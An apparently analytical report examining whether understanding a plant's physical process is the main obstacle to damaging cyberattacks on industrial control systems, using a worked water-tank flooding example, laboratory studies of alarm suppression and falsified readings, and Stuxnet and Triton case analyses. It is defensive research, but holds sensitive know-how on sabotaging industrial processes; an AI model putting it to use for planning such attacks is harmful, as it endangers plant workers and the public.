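# Process comprehension as the bottleneck for physically damaging cyberattacks

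## What has to happen for a cyberattack to damage a plant?

Waterworks, refineries, power stations and factories run on computers that read instruments and drive machinery. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, operator screens, servers and networks that run an industrial process. Criminals, activists and intelligence services break into industrial companies, and some of them reach these systems, but very few of those have damaged machinery or hurt anyone.

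A common explanation among industrial security researchers for why intruders fail to cause physical damage is that they do not understand the plant they have broken into. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) calls this missing knowledge process comprehension, meaning an understanding of the physical and computational features of a plant that keep its service running safely. If its scarcity is the main obstacle for attackers, then anything that makes it easier to acquire deserves attention, and AI models are an obvious candidate. Judging whether it is the main obstacle requires some idea of what an intruder has to do to break a machine.

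### A water tank and its computers

In a small town's water system, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs the same stored logic over and over. The PLC compares the reading with the set point, the level engineers have chosen, and starts the pump that fills the tank if the water has dropped too far. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. The water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the PLC stops the pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes control loops in general this way, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

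An operator follows the loop on a screen, the human-machine interface, and can change the set point or run the pump by hand. People in the control room monitor the water only through a number that the sensor produced and the PLC passed on, so anyone who can falsify that number can mislead the operator as well as the controller.

Larger sites add two more computers. A historian stores past readings, which engineers use to study how the plant has behaved. Engineers use an engineering workstation to write the PLC's logic and load it onto the PLC.

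Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate controller with its own sensors and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. According to NIST, these systems are found mostly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. A town water tank is unlikely to need one. Designers traditionally kept the SIS physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in one could not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate. There are usually mechanical safeguards too, such as an overflow pipe on the tank or a relief valve on a pressure vessel. These have no network connection, so an intruder cannot switch them off remotely.

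### From entry to effect

An intruder in the water utility's network can read files and watch traffic. If the intruder can also reach the PLC from there, sending it commands may take little skill. Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, point out that most industrial protocols neither encrypt messages nor authenticate the sender, and that PLCs run for years without software updates. But getting into the network and sending commands to the PLC are not enough to produce a chosen physical result.

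Suppose the intruder starts the pump and leaves it on. The water level in the tank rises and an alarm sounds. An operator stops the pump from the control screen, or drives out and shuts a valve. If nobody does either, the excess water drains through the overflow pipe into a ditch. To cause a worse outcome, the intruder would have to know which alarms exist, how fast the tank fills, how much strain the pump can withstand and where the water goes.

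In *Rocking the pocket book*, a study of attacks on a simulated chemical plant, Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) wrote a sentence that the field still repeats: "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system". In their example, an attacker who blindly overheats a tank will probably trip the emergency shutdown and open the relief valves, as the engineers intended. Changing a process also has side effects that a list of commands does not show. Heating a vessel usually raises its pressure, and stopping a pump builds up pressure upstream. Timing matters too, because a safety shutdown that takes minutes cannot prevent harm that takes seconds, while harm that takes hours gives the operators a chance to notice.

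### Nuisance, disruption and physical damage

Intruders did overflow a tank at Muleshoe, Texas, spilling roughly a couple of residential swimming pools of water. The spill became a major news story and the subject of a congressional hearing, which irritated Dale Peterson, who runs an industrial security conference. In *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, Peterson (2026) proposed a public score for such events, on which Muleshoe gets 0.0. The score is the product of severity, reach and duration, each rated from 1 to 10, divided by 100.

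A cyberattack on a plant can cause a nuisance, disruption or physical damage. A nuisance is an effect that staff correct without any real loss of service. Disruption stops or degrades a service that the operator can restore. Physical damage is harm to equipment, the environment or people. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) said that most of the work by pro-Russian hacktivists on industrial equipment created "nuisance effects", but warned that they had techniques that could physically threaten insecure and misconfigured sites.

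On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million people. They disrupted communications with the sites, but Paganini's summary of the official findings, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026), reports no interruption of electricity or heat. A second, less publicised attack that day hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska (2026), the national incident response team, a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, and the plant stopped its combined generation of heat and electricity. The attack disrupted an industrial process, but CERT Polska's announcement mentions no broken turbine.

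In the first Polish attack, the attackers erased or corrupted the firmware of control devices, and some of those devices may never start again. For the question of process comprehension, this belongs with disruption, even though it is strictly harm to equipment. Ruining a controller requires knowledge of the controller, which is a computer, but not of wind turbines.

Published statistics need the same care. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 deliberate cyberattacks with "physical consequences" in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The phrase covers production delays and outages as well as broken equipment and injuries. Historically, only about 30 percent of the cases involved a compromise of the control equipment. In another 30 percent the company shut down as a precaution, in 30 percent production depended on an office system that had failed, and in the remaining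 10 percent the trouble came through suppliers or customers. The public accounts for 2025 had too little detail to repeat the breakdown. Ginter's employer, Waterfall, sells industrial security products and produced the report with ICS STRIVE, a repository of industrial incidents, but the report lists every incident it counted and describes its count as an underestimate.

Peterson (2026) reports in *Number of Cyber Incidents with a Physical Impact Down in 2025* that 23 of the 57 incidents that year were ransomware attacks on office or plant systems. By Peterson's count, all but 10 of the 76 incidents in 2024 started with ransomware or another IT incident, and many of the other 10 were at small water utilities with equipment connected directly to the internet.

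Disruption can still do enormous economic harm to a manufacturer, even if the attacker doesn't understand the production process. An apparent ransomware attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month in 2025, and Ginter and colleagues put the cost to the British economy at about 2.5 billion dollars. On Peterson's scale that attack scores 3.7, above the 2.9 of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The argument about process comprehension concerns only physical damage through the control system, and the large number of disruptive incidents is poor evidence for or against it.

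### The two-stage kill chain

The standard account of how an attacker gets from entry to physical effect is Assante and Lee's *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (2015). They started from a 2011 Lockheed Martin model that broke an office intrusion into steps so that defenders could look for each one. They argued that an attack on a plant needs a second sequence of steps after these.

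Stage 1 is an ordinary intrusion. The attacker researches the target, prepares a tool or picks a route, gets in, sets up a channel for control, and then stays to collect information. Companies keep much of the useful information about their processes and engineering on office networks, and suppliers hold some of it. Many attackers stop there because espionage is often worth more to them than sabotage. The Havex campaign gathered data from thousands of sites over at least three years, but nobody had documented a second stage when Assante and Lee wrote.

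In Stage 2, the attacker first develops an attack for one particular installation. The attacker normally does this away from the plant, using stolen data, which makes this phase very hard for the victim to detect. The attacker then tests the attack on similar or identically configured equipment, which can mean buying the same hardware and software if the attack is ambitious. After testing, the attacker delivers, installs and triggers it, perhaps with false readings to keep the operators calm. Months or more may separate Stage 1 from Stage 2. Assante and Lee cite Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site, as a campaign that completed both.

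They also rank the goals by difficulty. Denying operators the use of the control system is much easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, and being able to repeat that manipulation later is harder still. They believe an attacker must know the process intimately, along with the engineering decisions behind it and the design of the safety system, to cause physical destruction reliably.

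Green and colleagues accept the kill chain's outline but object that it presents "Attack Development and Tuning" as a single stage, with few details of how attackers get from reconnaissance to execution, what information they need or how they would collect it. The criticism is fair, though the gap is understandable because Assante and Lee wrote for defenders who want to catch intruders, and defenders cannot observe this stage. The gap matters when asking which step holds attackers back, because most of the answer depends on what happens in this stage.

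Krotofil and colleagues divide an attack into access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup. Discovery means reconstructing the plant's layout and how it works, and they call it the most difficult and time-consuming of the five stages. Control means learning how the process responds when something changes, and the attacker can learn part of that only from the running plant. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019), which uses the same five stages, estimates that discovery and control may take months or years after the attacker first gets in.

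### The bottleneck thesis

The strongest form of the thesis is that understanding the plant is the bottleneck for an attacker who wants to cause specific physical damage at a plant with working safeguards. This means that making the plant easier to understand would raise the attacker's chance of success more than making any other step easier by the same amount.

If understanding the process is the bottleneck, improving it should raise an attacker's chance of success more than easier entry would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a one in two chance of getting in, a one in two chance of being able to command the equipment once inside, and a one in fifty chance of then knowing enough to cause the damage. The whole attempt succeeds one time in 200. Guaranteed entry would improve that only to one in 100, while raising the third chance to one in two would improve it to one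 in eight. All three chances would then be equal, so understanding would no longer be the bottleneck. Nobody has measured the real chances, and they surely differ between an exposed village pumping station and a refinery.

The rarity of damaging attacks fits the thesis but is only weak evidence for it. Attackers may hold back because they fear retaliation, because spying is more useful to them, or because a simpler disruptive attack already serves their purpose. Signs that attackers are trying to learn how a plant works are somewhat better evidence, since people seldom put effort into getting something they already have or do not need. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that the industrial security company Dragos has seen some intruders move from broad scanning to mapping control loops.

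The most direct evidence against the thesis would be repeated physical damage by people who plainly did not understand the plant, and there is already some. A December 2025 advisory from the United States and partner governments, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes pro-Russian hacktivists as "frequently misunderstanding the processes they aim to disrupt" and unable to anticipate the effects, but says they have caused actual harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy lists physical damage among the results. How much this counts against the thesis depends on the sites. A ruined pump at a waterworks with its controls open to the internet would show that attackers can do damage without understanding the process where safeguards are thin. That would be a real exception, but weak evidence about a chemical plant with an SIS.

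A reliable method that works without detailed knowledge would also count against the thesis. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues describe what may be such a method. Given only an abstract diagram of how information flows through a simulated chemical plant, it tends to pick out the sensors whose falsified readings shut the plant down fastest. They count an emergency shutdown as "process damage", but by the definitions above it is disruption, and often it is the safety system working as intended. To refute the thesis, the method would have to get past the shutdown and break equipment.

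The thesis would also fail if attackers who understood a plant kept failing for other reasons, such as being unable to get in or to test what they had built. It could also go out of date. Green, Knowles and colleagues (2021), in *PCaaD*, call the step after access the "primary challenge" and try to automate part of it by recognising standard blocks of vendor code in a PLC's memory. If such tools, or AI models, made plant knowledge easy to obtain and damaging attacks stayed just as rare, the real obstacle would have been something other than process comprehension.

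## What must an attacker understand about the plant?

Green and colleagues' 2017 definition of process comprehension covers every physical and computational feature that helps keep a plant's service running safely, including pipe widths and controller code.

An attacker needs to understand only enough of the process to cause a particular result, and even most of the plant's own staff don't understand all of it. How much is enough depends on the result. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Industrial Physical Processes*, by Ceccato, Driouich and colleagues, calls adequate process comprehension the main challenge for attackers "with a precise goal". An attacker who only wants the plant to stop can understand much less.

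An attacker needs to know five things about the plant: what each signal represents, how the process responds over time, which states cause damage, which safeguards could prevent that damage, and what operators will see and do. This five-part division is this report's own, as Green and colleagues do not break the definition down further.

### Five parts, one tank

An example with invented numbers shows why each part matters. Suppose a water tank has straight sides, a depth of 2 metres and a base of 2 square metres. Its level sensor reads 55. A pump adds water faster than the town draws it off, so the tank gains 0.006 cubic metres per second. An intruder who controls the pump wants to flood the room around the tank.

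The intruder has to know what the 55 means. If it is a percentage, the tank holds 1.1 metres of water and has 0.9 metres of headroom. If it is a depth in centimetres, the headroom is 1.45 metres. A control system holds each value at a numbered address, called a point, and engineers may give the point a readable name, called a tag. Some points correspond to a physical sensor or actuator, while others hold a result the controller has calculated. Green and colleagues describe matching points and tags to the physical process as one of the most time-consuming tasks an attacker faces. An intruder who matches them incorrectly may start the wrong pump, or change a number that affects no machine.

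Plant staff misread signals too. Krotofil's doctoral thesis, *Security of Cyber Physical Systems* (2023), describes the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. A miscalibrated gauge showed the level in a tower falling while the tower was overfilling with flammable liquid, and an operator kept filling it. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In a milder case, two engineers at a pumping station scaled the same kind of signal differently, so the on-site screen and the remote display showed different values.

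If the 55 is a percentage, the tank has 0.9 metres of headroom. The level rises at the net inflow divided by the area of the base, which is 0.006 ÷ 2, or 0.003 metres per second, so the tank fills in 300 seconds. An intruder who took the 55 for centimetres would expect 483 seconds, and the tank would overflow about three minutes earlier than planned. The 300-second figure holds only while the town's demand stays the same.

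Few processes are as simple as a tank filling at a steady rate. Control engineers often describe a process's response with three quantities: the gain, which is how far the process moves for a given change in the controller's output; the dead time, which is how long it takes to start moving; and the time constant, which describes how fast it moves once it starts. Krotofil notes that a chemical reactor may burst within minutes, but burning out a motor takes hours. An attacker who does not know the timing cannot tell how long to maintain and conceal the manipulation.

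An attacker must also know what will break. A flooded room may ruin electrical equipment, or the water may run down a floor drain. For other equipment, the damage threshold is harder to guess. In one experiment on a water treatment testbed, Krotofil and the research centre iTrust controlled the equipment as they intended and raised the pressure across a filter to nearly eight times its normal value. According to the filter's documentation, that was still too little to damage the membranes.

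Experience of running a process does not automatically teach someone how to damage it. Krotofil describes a group of engineers who had to devise an attack on a cookie factory and all proposed some version of adding too much salt. At a real food factory, an emergency flushing system failed and too much product sat in the pipes, which clogged and had to be removed. None of the engineers had suggested this. The age and wear of equipment also matter. The 2009 accident at Russia's Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station, which killed 75 people, happened partly because vibration had worn down the bolts that held a turbine in place. The turbine was 29 years and 10 months into a specified working life of 30 years, so limits meant for a new machine would have been a poor guide to what it could withstand.

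Safeguards can make a correct calculation irrelevant. Suppose the tank has an overflow pipe, 10 centimetres below the rim, that can carry 0.007 cubic metres per second. Only 0.006 is coming in, so the water rises to the pipe and stops there, however long the pump runs. The controller does not operate the pipe, and the pipe does not appear in its logic. An intruder who had read all of that logic and worked out the 300 seconds correctly would still wrongly expect a flood.

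The intruder must also account for the operators. If the tank had no overflow pipe and an alarm sounded when it was 80 percent full, the water would take 167 seconds to rise the half metre to the alarm level and another 133 seconds to reach the rim. An operator who stopped the pump within two minutes of the alarm would prevent the flood with at least 13 seconds to spare. The intruder would have to know that the alarm exists, whether anyone is on duty, and how quickly they tend to act.

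Falsifying the level reading might keep the alarm silent, but then the attacker also has to know what a normal reading looks like and who else could notice. Staff may make regular rounds, and Green and colleagues mention that utilities publish advice on what to do if the water tastes odd. They also point out that an intruder in an office network can often stay hidden by erasing records, but that this would not hide physical effects such as water on the floor.

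### What the two-tank study found

Green and colleagues used a small laboratory installation, with equipment typical of a real utility, to show where an attacker would get this information. It had two water tanks, a PLC, a local operator screen, a historian, and a second controller that reported to a remote control centre. Their goal was to move water from Tank 1 to Tank 2 until Tank 2 flooded, without the operators noticing.

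They then went through the sources an intruder might obtain. Each has something to contribute, and each leaves a gap.

| Source | What an attacker can learn from it | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller logic with engineers' comments | What each part of the program is for, and which point belongs to which valve or pump | Mechanical equipment that the controller does not operate |
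| Controller logic without comments | The structure of the program and the addresses it uses | What those addresses stand for |
| Operator screens | The process as operators see it, what they can control, and how the system scales raw values | Equipment and safeguards that do not appear on the screen |
| Historian | Readable names for recorded points, and which of them matter to managers | How the equipment works together |
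| Network traffic | Which devices exchange data, how often, and the current values | What each value represents |
| Piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) | The complete layout, the type and size of equipment, and mechanical parts | Current values, and the conditions under which the program lets a pump start |
| Manuals and procedures | The limits of individual components, and the routines for inspections and complaints | How this plant combines the components |

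A copy of a PLC's control logic from an engineer's workstation or a backup server can include titles and descriptions that explain what each step does. A copy of the same logic taken from the PLC itself may contain only bare addresses, which Green and colleagues call extremely difficult to analyse without further information. That is their worst case, and where engineers have given the points readable names, those names can survive in the PLC.

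Operator screens show an attacker both how the process works and what the operators would notice. Network traffic becomes useful only after the attacker has matched its values to equipment, perhaps using names from the historian. A recording of the traffic then provides a good description of how the plant normally behaves.

The P&ID, the drawing of how pipes, equipment and instruments connect, showed two features that the PLC's logic would not have revealed. Check valves physically stopped water from flowing the wrong way, so an attacker would have to drop any plan that relied on reversing the flow. Tank 1 also had a second level sensor, connected directly to the controller that reported to the remote centre. An attacker who had deceived only the local screen would therefore have left the remote operators with a true reading of Tank 1. Because water that leaves Tank 1 in this scenario goes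 into Tank 2, a falling level in Tank 1 would have implied a rising level in Tank 2.

An attacker also has to consider how long the pump can run dry. Pumps of this type are damaged if they run dry for too long, and the manufacturer may publish the limit. Damaging the pump is a problem for an attacker who wants to flood a tank quietly, because people nearby may hear it and investigate.

The study concludes that no single source would have been enough, so an attacker would have to collect and reconcile several. Without detailed knowledge, the attacker would be unlikely to achieve more than disruption that staff detect at once. The study is persuasive about what a careful attack on two tanks requires, but it is much weaker evidence of how difficult the work is. The researchers ran the testbed themselves and already had the right answers. They did not test how long outsiders given the same files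 would take or how often they would fail. The small scale also made some things too easy. The PLC had only one analogue sensor in use, so there was no doubt about which signal it was, whereas a large plant may have thousands of sensors.

Later researchers have questioned how much of the collecting and reconciling is necessary. In *PCaaD* (2021), Green and colleagues set out to show that an attacker could practically obtain process comprehension by stealth from a PLC alone, contrary to what they described as the consensus. Ceccato and colleagues built a tool that infers an approximate model of a process from changes in controllers' memory. Other security work assumes the attacker already has this knowledge. For example, *RISK* (2026) presents a method for finding weaknesses that operators would discover too late for the plant to recover, and it assumes the attacker already understands the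 process through reconnaissance. That assumption is sensible for a worst-case audit, but it means the results cannot be used to judge how hard that understanding is to get.

### Why a chemical plant is harder

The level in a tank depends on one inflow and one outflow, but in the two simulated chemical plants Krotofil studied for a doctorate, almost everything affects everything else. The Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in control engineering since the early 1990s, has 41 measurements and 12 valves. The other plant makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives, and has ten main processing units.

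The vinyl acetate plant combines ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid in a reactor. An unwanted side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide. Equipment downstream separates the product and sends unused gas back to the reactor, and a heat exchanger uses the hot outflow to warm the incoming feed. Recycling material and heat saves money, but it also lets a disturbance in one section spread through the rest of the plant and return to where it started.

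The controllers add to the difficulty because each is designed to hold its own measurement steady. When an attacker disturbs one, others react, sometimes counteracting each other. Many responses are also non-linear, so doubling a change does not double its effect. In one of Krotofil's experiments, a barely visible ripple in a vessel's pressure came with a ripple about 150 times as large in its outflow.

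The time before an attack takes effect varies just as much. On the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, Krotofil studied what happens when a controller stops receiving new sensor readings and keeps acting on an old one. Depending on the sensor, the plant shut down within minutes or only after more than ten hours, and for a few sensors it never reached an unsafe state. Some of these times more than doubled when the plant had been running steadily beforehand. The results apply only to the control scheme Krotofil tested. Engineers have designed several schemes for this plant, and each would need a new analysis.

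Krotofil argues that no engineering diagram is detailed enough to predict, for example, exactly how long a pressure wave will take to travel down a pipe. To find out, an attacker has to make small changes to the running process and watch what happens. Those tests may set off alarms, and Krotofil found hardly any published work on how to avoid that. The need to experiment helps defenders, who can look for small, unexplained fluctuations.

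The documents can also be wrong. In the published description of the vinyl acetate plant, the ethylene feed controls the pressure in the gas recycle loop, but in the software it controlled the pressure in a vessel called the absorber. Anyone relying on the description would have been wrong about which part of the plant a change to the feed would affect.

Sometimes the plant does not measure the value an attacker needs. Krotofil wanted to reduce the plant's output over a long period without an obvious cause, and to compare ways of doing so, which required knowing how much vinyl acetate was leaving the reactor. The simulated plant had no chemical analyser at that point, because companies install these expensive instruments only where safety or quality justifies the cost. The temperature at the reactor exit showed whether the reaction was speeding up or slowing down, but not how much vinyl acetate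 was leaving. The first direct measurement of the product came hours later, at the end of the refining section.

Krotofil worked around this by reading the simulation program's internal variables and calculating the amount from them. This step would be considerably harder at a real plant, where an attacker has no such program to read unless the company keeps a good model of its own.

In the thesis, Krotofil first planned to ruin the reactor's catalyst, the costly material that speeds up the reaction, by overheating it. The technical literature gives the temperatures that destroy the catalyst, so the damaging state was known. But the overheated outflow caused condensation in the heat exchanger, which set off an alarm. Krotofil suppressed it, and the disturbance spread to the absorber, where the liquid level fell and set off another alarm. Krotofil suppressed that one too. This kept the operators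 from responding, but it did not stop the disturbance from reaching the distillation column. The column hit a safety limit, and the plant shut itself down before the catalyst had been hot for long enough to be ruined.

Krotofil settled for lost production, worth about $11,500 a day in one of the simulated attacks. Under the definitions used for real incidents, this is disruption, because the company could restore its output once the attack ended. The thesis shows in detail how hard it is to control a chemical process for a hostile purpose, but its one attempt to destroy part of the vinyl acetate plant failed.

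The work on the vinyl acetate plant took almost a year and a half, from first learning about the process to the final results. A real attacker might need less time or more. Krotofil was developing methods as well as using them, and a government team with its own chemical engineers might be quicker. But Krotofil also had a complete copy of the plant and could crash it as often as necessary, with no operators to notice.

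### General knowledge, documents and experience

The bottleneck argument depends heavily on where this understanding comes from. Some of it is general engineering knowledge, which anyone can learn without breaking into anything. The formula for the filling tank is school physics. Textbooks and journals cover the chemistry of vinyl acetate and typical safety limits, and public databases describe how similar plants have failed by accident.

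General knowledge of a process does not fully carry over from one plant to another. Two companies that use the same chemical reaction will buy different pumps and valves. Those choices affect the size of the pipes and tanks, which in turn affects how the engineers control the process. Green and colleagues make the same point about waterworks, where the scale, age and configuration of the equipment vary. They expect that an attacker could reuse techniques but would have to develop process comprehension again at each site.

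Defenders face the same limit when they try to learn from one another's incidents. *XPhysICS* (2026), a system for applying the lessons of one attack to other plants, addresses the problem that incident reports describe events in terms of the original plant's tags, components, logic and layout. Even if a second plant has a pump and a tank with similar labels, the same physical effect may not be possible there. A detailed public report on a past attack is therefore less useful for attacking another plant than it may seem.

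An attacker can get much of the missing knowledge from documents about the particular site, including the P&ID, the commented logic, lists of instruments and alarms, and charts of which conditions trigger which shutdown. These documents are confidential, but an intruder needs no industrial skills to take them from office networks or suppliers. A 2022 advisory from two US agencies, the National Security Agency and CISA, treats gathering such intelligence as a separate step, according to SecurityWeek. The agencies list open sources, insiders and the company's IT network as possible sources.

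Site documents may also be getting easier to use. Companies used to scatter them over many machines, but Krotofil describes newer engineering software that brings them together. A single record for a pressure sensor can include its purpose, range, tag and place on the P&ID. An intruder who reached such a system would find much of the matching already done, work that Green and colleagues describe as slow. They advise companies to restrict access to anything that links points to physical equipment. In 2018 the security company FireEye found large numbers of sensitive engineering documents on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Users had uploaded them without realising that others could download them.

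The attacker also needs tacit knowledge, the things that staff know from experience and have never written down. Suppose that leaves have half blocked the overflow pipe on the invented tank, so that it carries only 0.0035 cubic metres per second. The water reaches the pipe after 267 seconds. From then on, inflow exceeds outflow by 0.0025 cubic metres per second, so the level rises at 0.00125 metres per second and takes another 80 seconds to cover the last 10 centimetres. The tank floods after all, in a little under six minutes. An attacker can find the formula in any textbook and the size of the pipe on the drawing, but only the person who clears the leaves knows that the pipe carries less water than its size suggests.

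Green and colleagues say that the specialised knowledge needed to investigate a control system is hard to find in public sources, and that people often build it up through hands-on work in real facilities. This claim from practitioners is plausible, but the study does not test it. If it is right, insiders and former engineers would have an advantage over people who have only attacked office networks.

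Experienced staff can be mistaken as well. Krotofil cites a case of two identical plants that were both vibrating. One reported the problem and ran at reduced load. The other reported no problem, ran at full power and ended up with significant damage to its nuclear fuel system. Authorised staff at the second plant had changed a filter on the sensor signal to remove high-frequency noise, which was the sign of the vibration.

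An attacker cannot learn everything about a plant from textbooks, files or staff. Operators seldom see a process far outside its normal range, and engineers tune and test controllers for the conditions they expect. Outside those conditions, the controls may behave erratically and the instruments may no longer measure properly. An attacker who wants to break equipment often has to push the process into such abnormal conditions, and may have to find out what happens there by trying it while the alarms and the safety shutdown are still working.

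## What do Stuxnet, Triton and the Ukrainian grid attacks show?

Researchers have studied three campaigns against real plants closely enough to compare them with the laboratory work. Stuxnet attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran from about 2007 to 2010. Attackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. In 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery. State-backed groups probably carried out all three campaigns, and they got much further than most intruders do. Only Stuxnet is likely to have broken machinery, and nobody outside Iran knows how much.

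### Stuxnet

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, tall cylinders with very fast rotors. The centrifuges are grouped into stages, which pass the gas from one to the next, and a complete chain of stages is called a cascade. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) reconstructs the Stuxnet attack from the malware's code, the physics of enrichment and Iranian television footage of the plant.

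Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was based on an old European design stolen by the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan, and Iran never managed to run it reliably. It compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by designing a protection system that could cope with constant breakage. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the shared pipes so that staff could replace it while the others kept running. If the valves cut off several centrifuges in one stage, the gas pressure there rose, so each stage had another valve to let the excess out. The control screens showed disconnected centrifuges as grey dots, which were so ordinary that they appear in official photographs of a presidential visit in 2008.

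This tolerance of failure made sabotage harder to notice. In most plants a run of broken machines would lead to an investigation, but the staff at Natanz were used to replacing them.

Langner found two different attacks in the code, both aimed at the rotors. Someone submitted a sample of the first to VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. It attacked the protection system, keeping gas from leaving parts of the cascade, which raised the pressure and therefore the strain on the rotors. Langner thinks, but isn't certain, that it also changed the calibration of the pressure instruments so that they showed normal pressure and the relief valves stayed shut. Meanwhile, the operators saw a recording of earlier, normal readings.

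This attack required every part of process comprehension. The attackers had to know which signal belonged to which valve or sensor, how the pressure would build up, how much strain would shorten a rotor's life, how each layer of protection would respond, and what the control room operators expected to see. This information was so detailed that Langner doubts anyone could have got it from network traffic and computer files alone. Saboteurs had previously supplied Iran's nuclear programme with doctored equipment, and Langner assumes that the Stuxnet team drew on the same experts.

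Such detailed knowledge goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, which by Langner's account would have made the first attack useless.

The second attack, from 2009, was about a tenth as complex. It drove the rotors too fast and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate dangerously. It left the protection system alone and did not need to replay recorded readings. The malware suspended the controller's normal program, so any screen that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal value. That value would have looked right because a centrifuge normally runs at one constant speed. This small piece of process knowledge saved the attackers a lot of programming. The attack was also less well hidden, since staff who took off their ear protection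 might have heard the machines slow down.

The largest addition in the 2009 version of Stuxnet was the ability to copy itself across trusted networks and USB sticks, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. Someone had to carry the first version to a computer at the plant, or pass it on in an infected engineering file. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost their route to the computers of authorised staff, or that other contractors had installed the system they now wanted to reach. On either explanation, the attackers already understood Natanz very well and had to put their new effort into access, so process comprehension was no longer their bottleneck.

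Langner also concludes that the attackers rehearsed on real machines. The code was too complex to work without thorough testing, and changes in pressure or speed affect an empty centrifuge quite differently from a full one. The test rig must therefore have been a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges containing real uranium hexafluoride. Langner infers this from the code and the physics and cites no witness or document, but it is hard to see how else the attackers could have known what their changes would do. Such a rig would have shown them how equipment behaves outside its normal range, which Krotofil could not learn from drawings.

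The number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed is much less certain. The most often quoted figure, about 1,000, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010). The main difficulty with any such count is that centrifuges also failed without an attack. The institute reported that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz, had said up to ten percent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a year anyway. By Langner's figures, about 4,000 were running in mid-2010, which would mean up to 400 ordinary failures a year. At that rate, a loss of 1,000 would equal two and a half years of normal breakage. It would stand out if it happened within a few weeks, but over a longer period quick replacement could hide much of it.

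Production figures are also inconclusive. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher in the following months, though the centrifuges still performed far below their design. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could have had another cause. He still estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran by two years, which is surprisingly exact given those doubts.

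Langner thinks the attackers kept the losses modest deliberately. Destroying all the running centrifuges at once would have exposed them, and it would have gained them little more time because Iran had about 5,000 spares. Slow, unexplained wear would also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The code gives this view some independent support. The first version monitored the centrifuges closely, apparently so that it could stop before a catastrophe. The second left the protection system working, although the attackers already had code to interfere with it. What the code would do is well established, but the attackers' intent is a reasonable inference and the amount of damage is still an estimate.

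### Triton

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), a US government-funded review of the public evidence, intruders had entered its office network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017. By the end of that month they had reached engineering workstations for the ordinary control system and the SIS. On 2 June a safety controller shut down and the refinery stopped for a week, which engineers blamed on a mechanical fault. On 4 August six safety controllers started a shutdown, and the refinery lost ten days and about $938,000 in revenue. Neither shutdown damaged equipment. E&E News, which interviewed people involved in the investigation, reported that the August event took only part of the complex offline.

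The safety controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, each have three processors that run the same program and compare their results. The August shutdown happened because this comparison failed while the malware was on the controllers. The controllers then stopped the plant, as they are designed to do when their own results may be unreliable.

Hardly anyone believes that the attackers meant to shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated the incident, assessed "with moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown inadvertently (quoted in Security Affairs). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* also attributes both shutdowns to a fault that the malware caused. It announces the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer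 at a Russian defence ministry research institute.

The disagreement is about what the attackers were preparing. The indictment alleges that Gladkikh and others designed Triton to disable the safety system so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The security consultancy Midnight Blue (2018), which analysed the code, gives two reasons for thinking that the attackers wanted more than a shutdown. They had broken into the ordinary control system as well as the safety system, and they repeatedly tried to install particular logic on the safety controllers when they could simply have stopped the controllers. Investigators found a backdoor through which the attackers could later have sent damaging code to the controllers, but they recovered no such code. Midnight Blue therefore treats the attackers' purpose as speculative.

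Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, and some observers told E&E News that the refinery might have been a convenient place to practise before attacking something else. People close to the investigation thought the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. These accounts are compatible, because a state can use one site to practise, prepare for a future conflict and develop a damaging attack. In each account, the shutdowns were a mistake that exposed the operation early.

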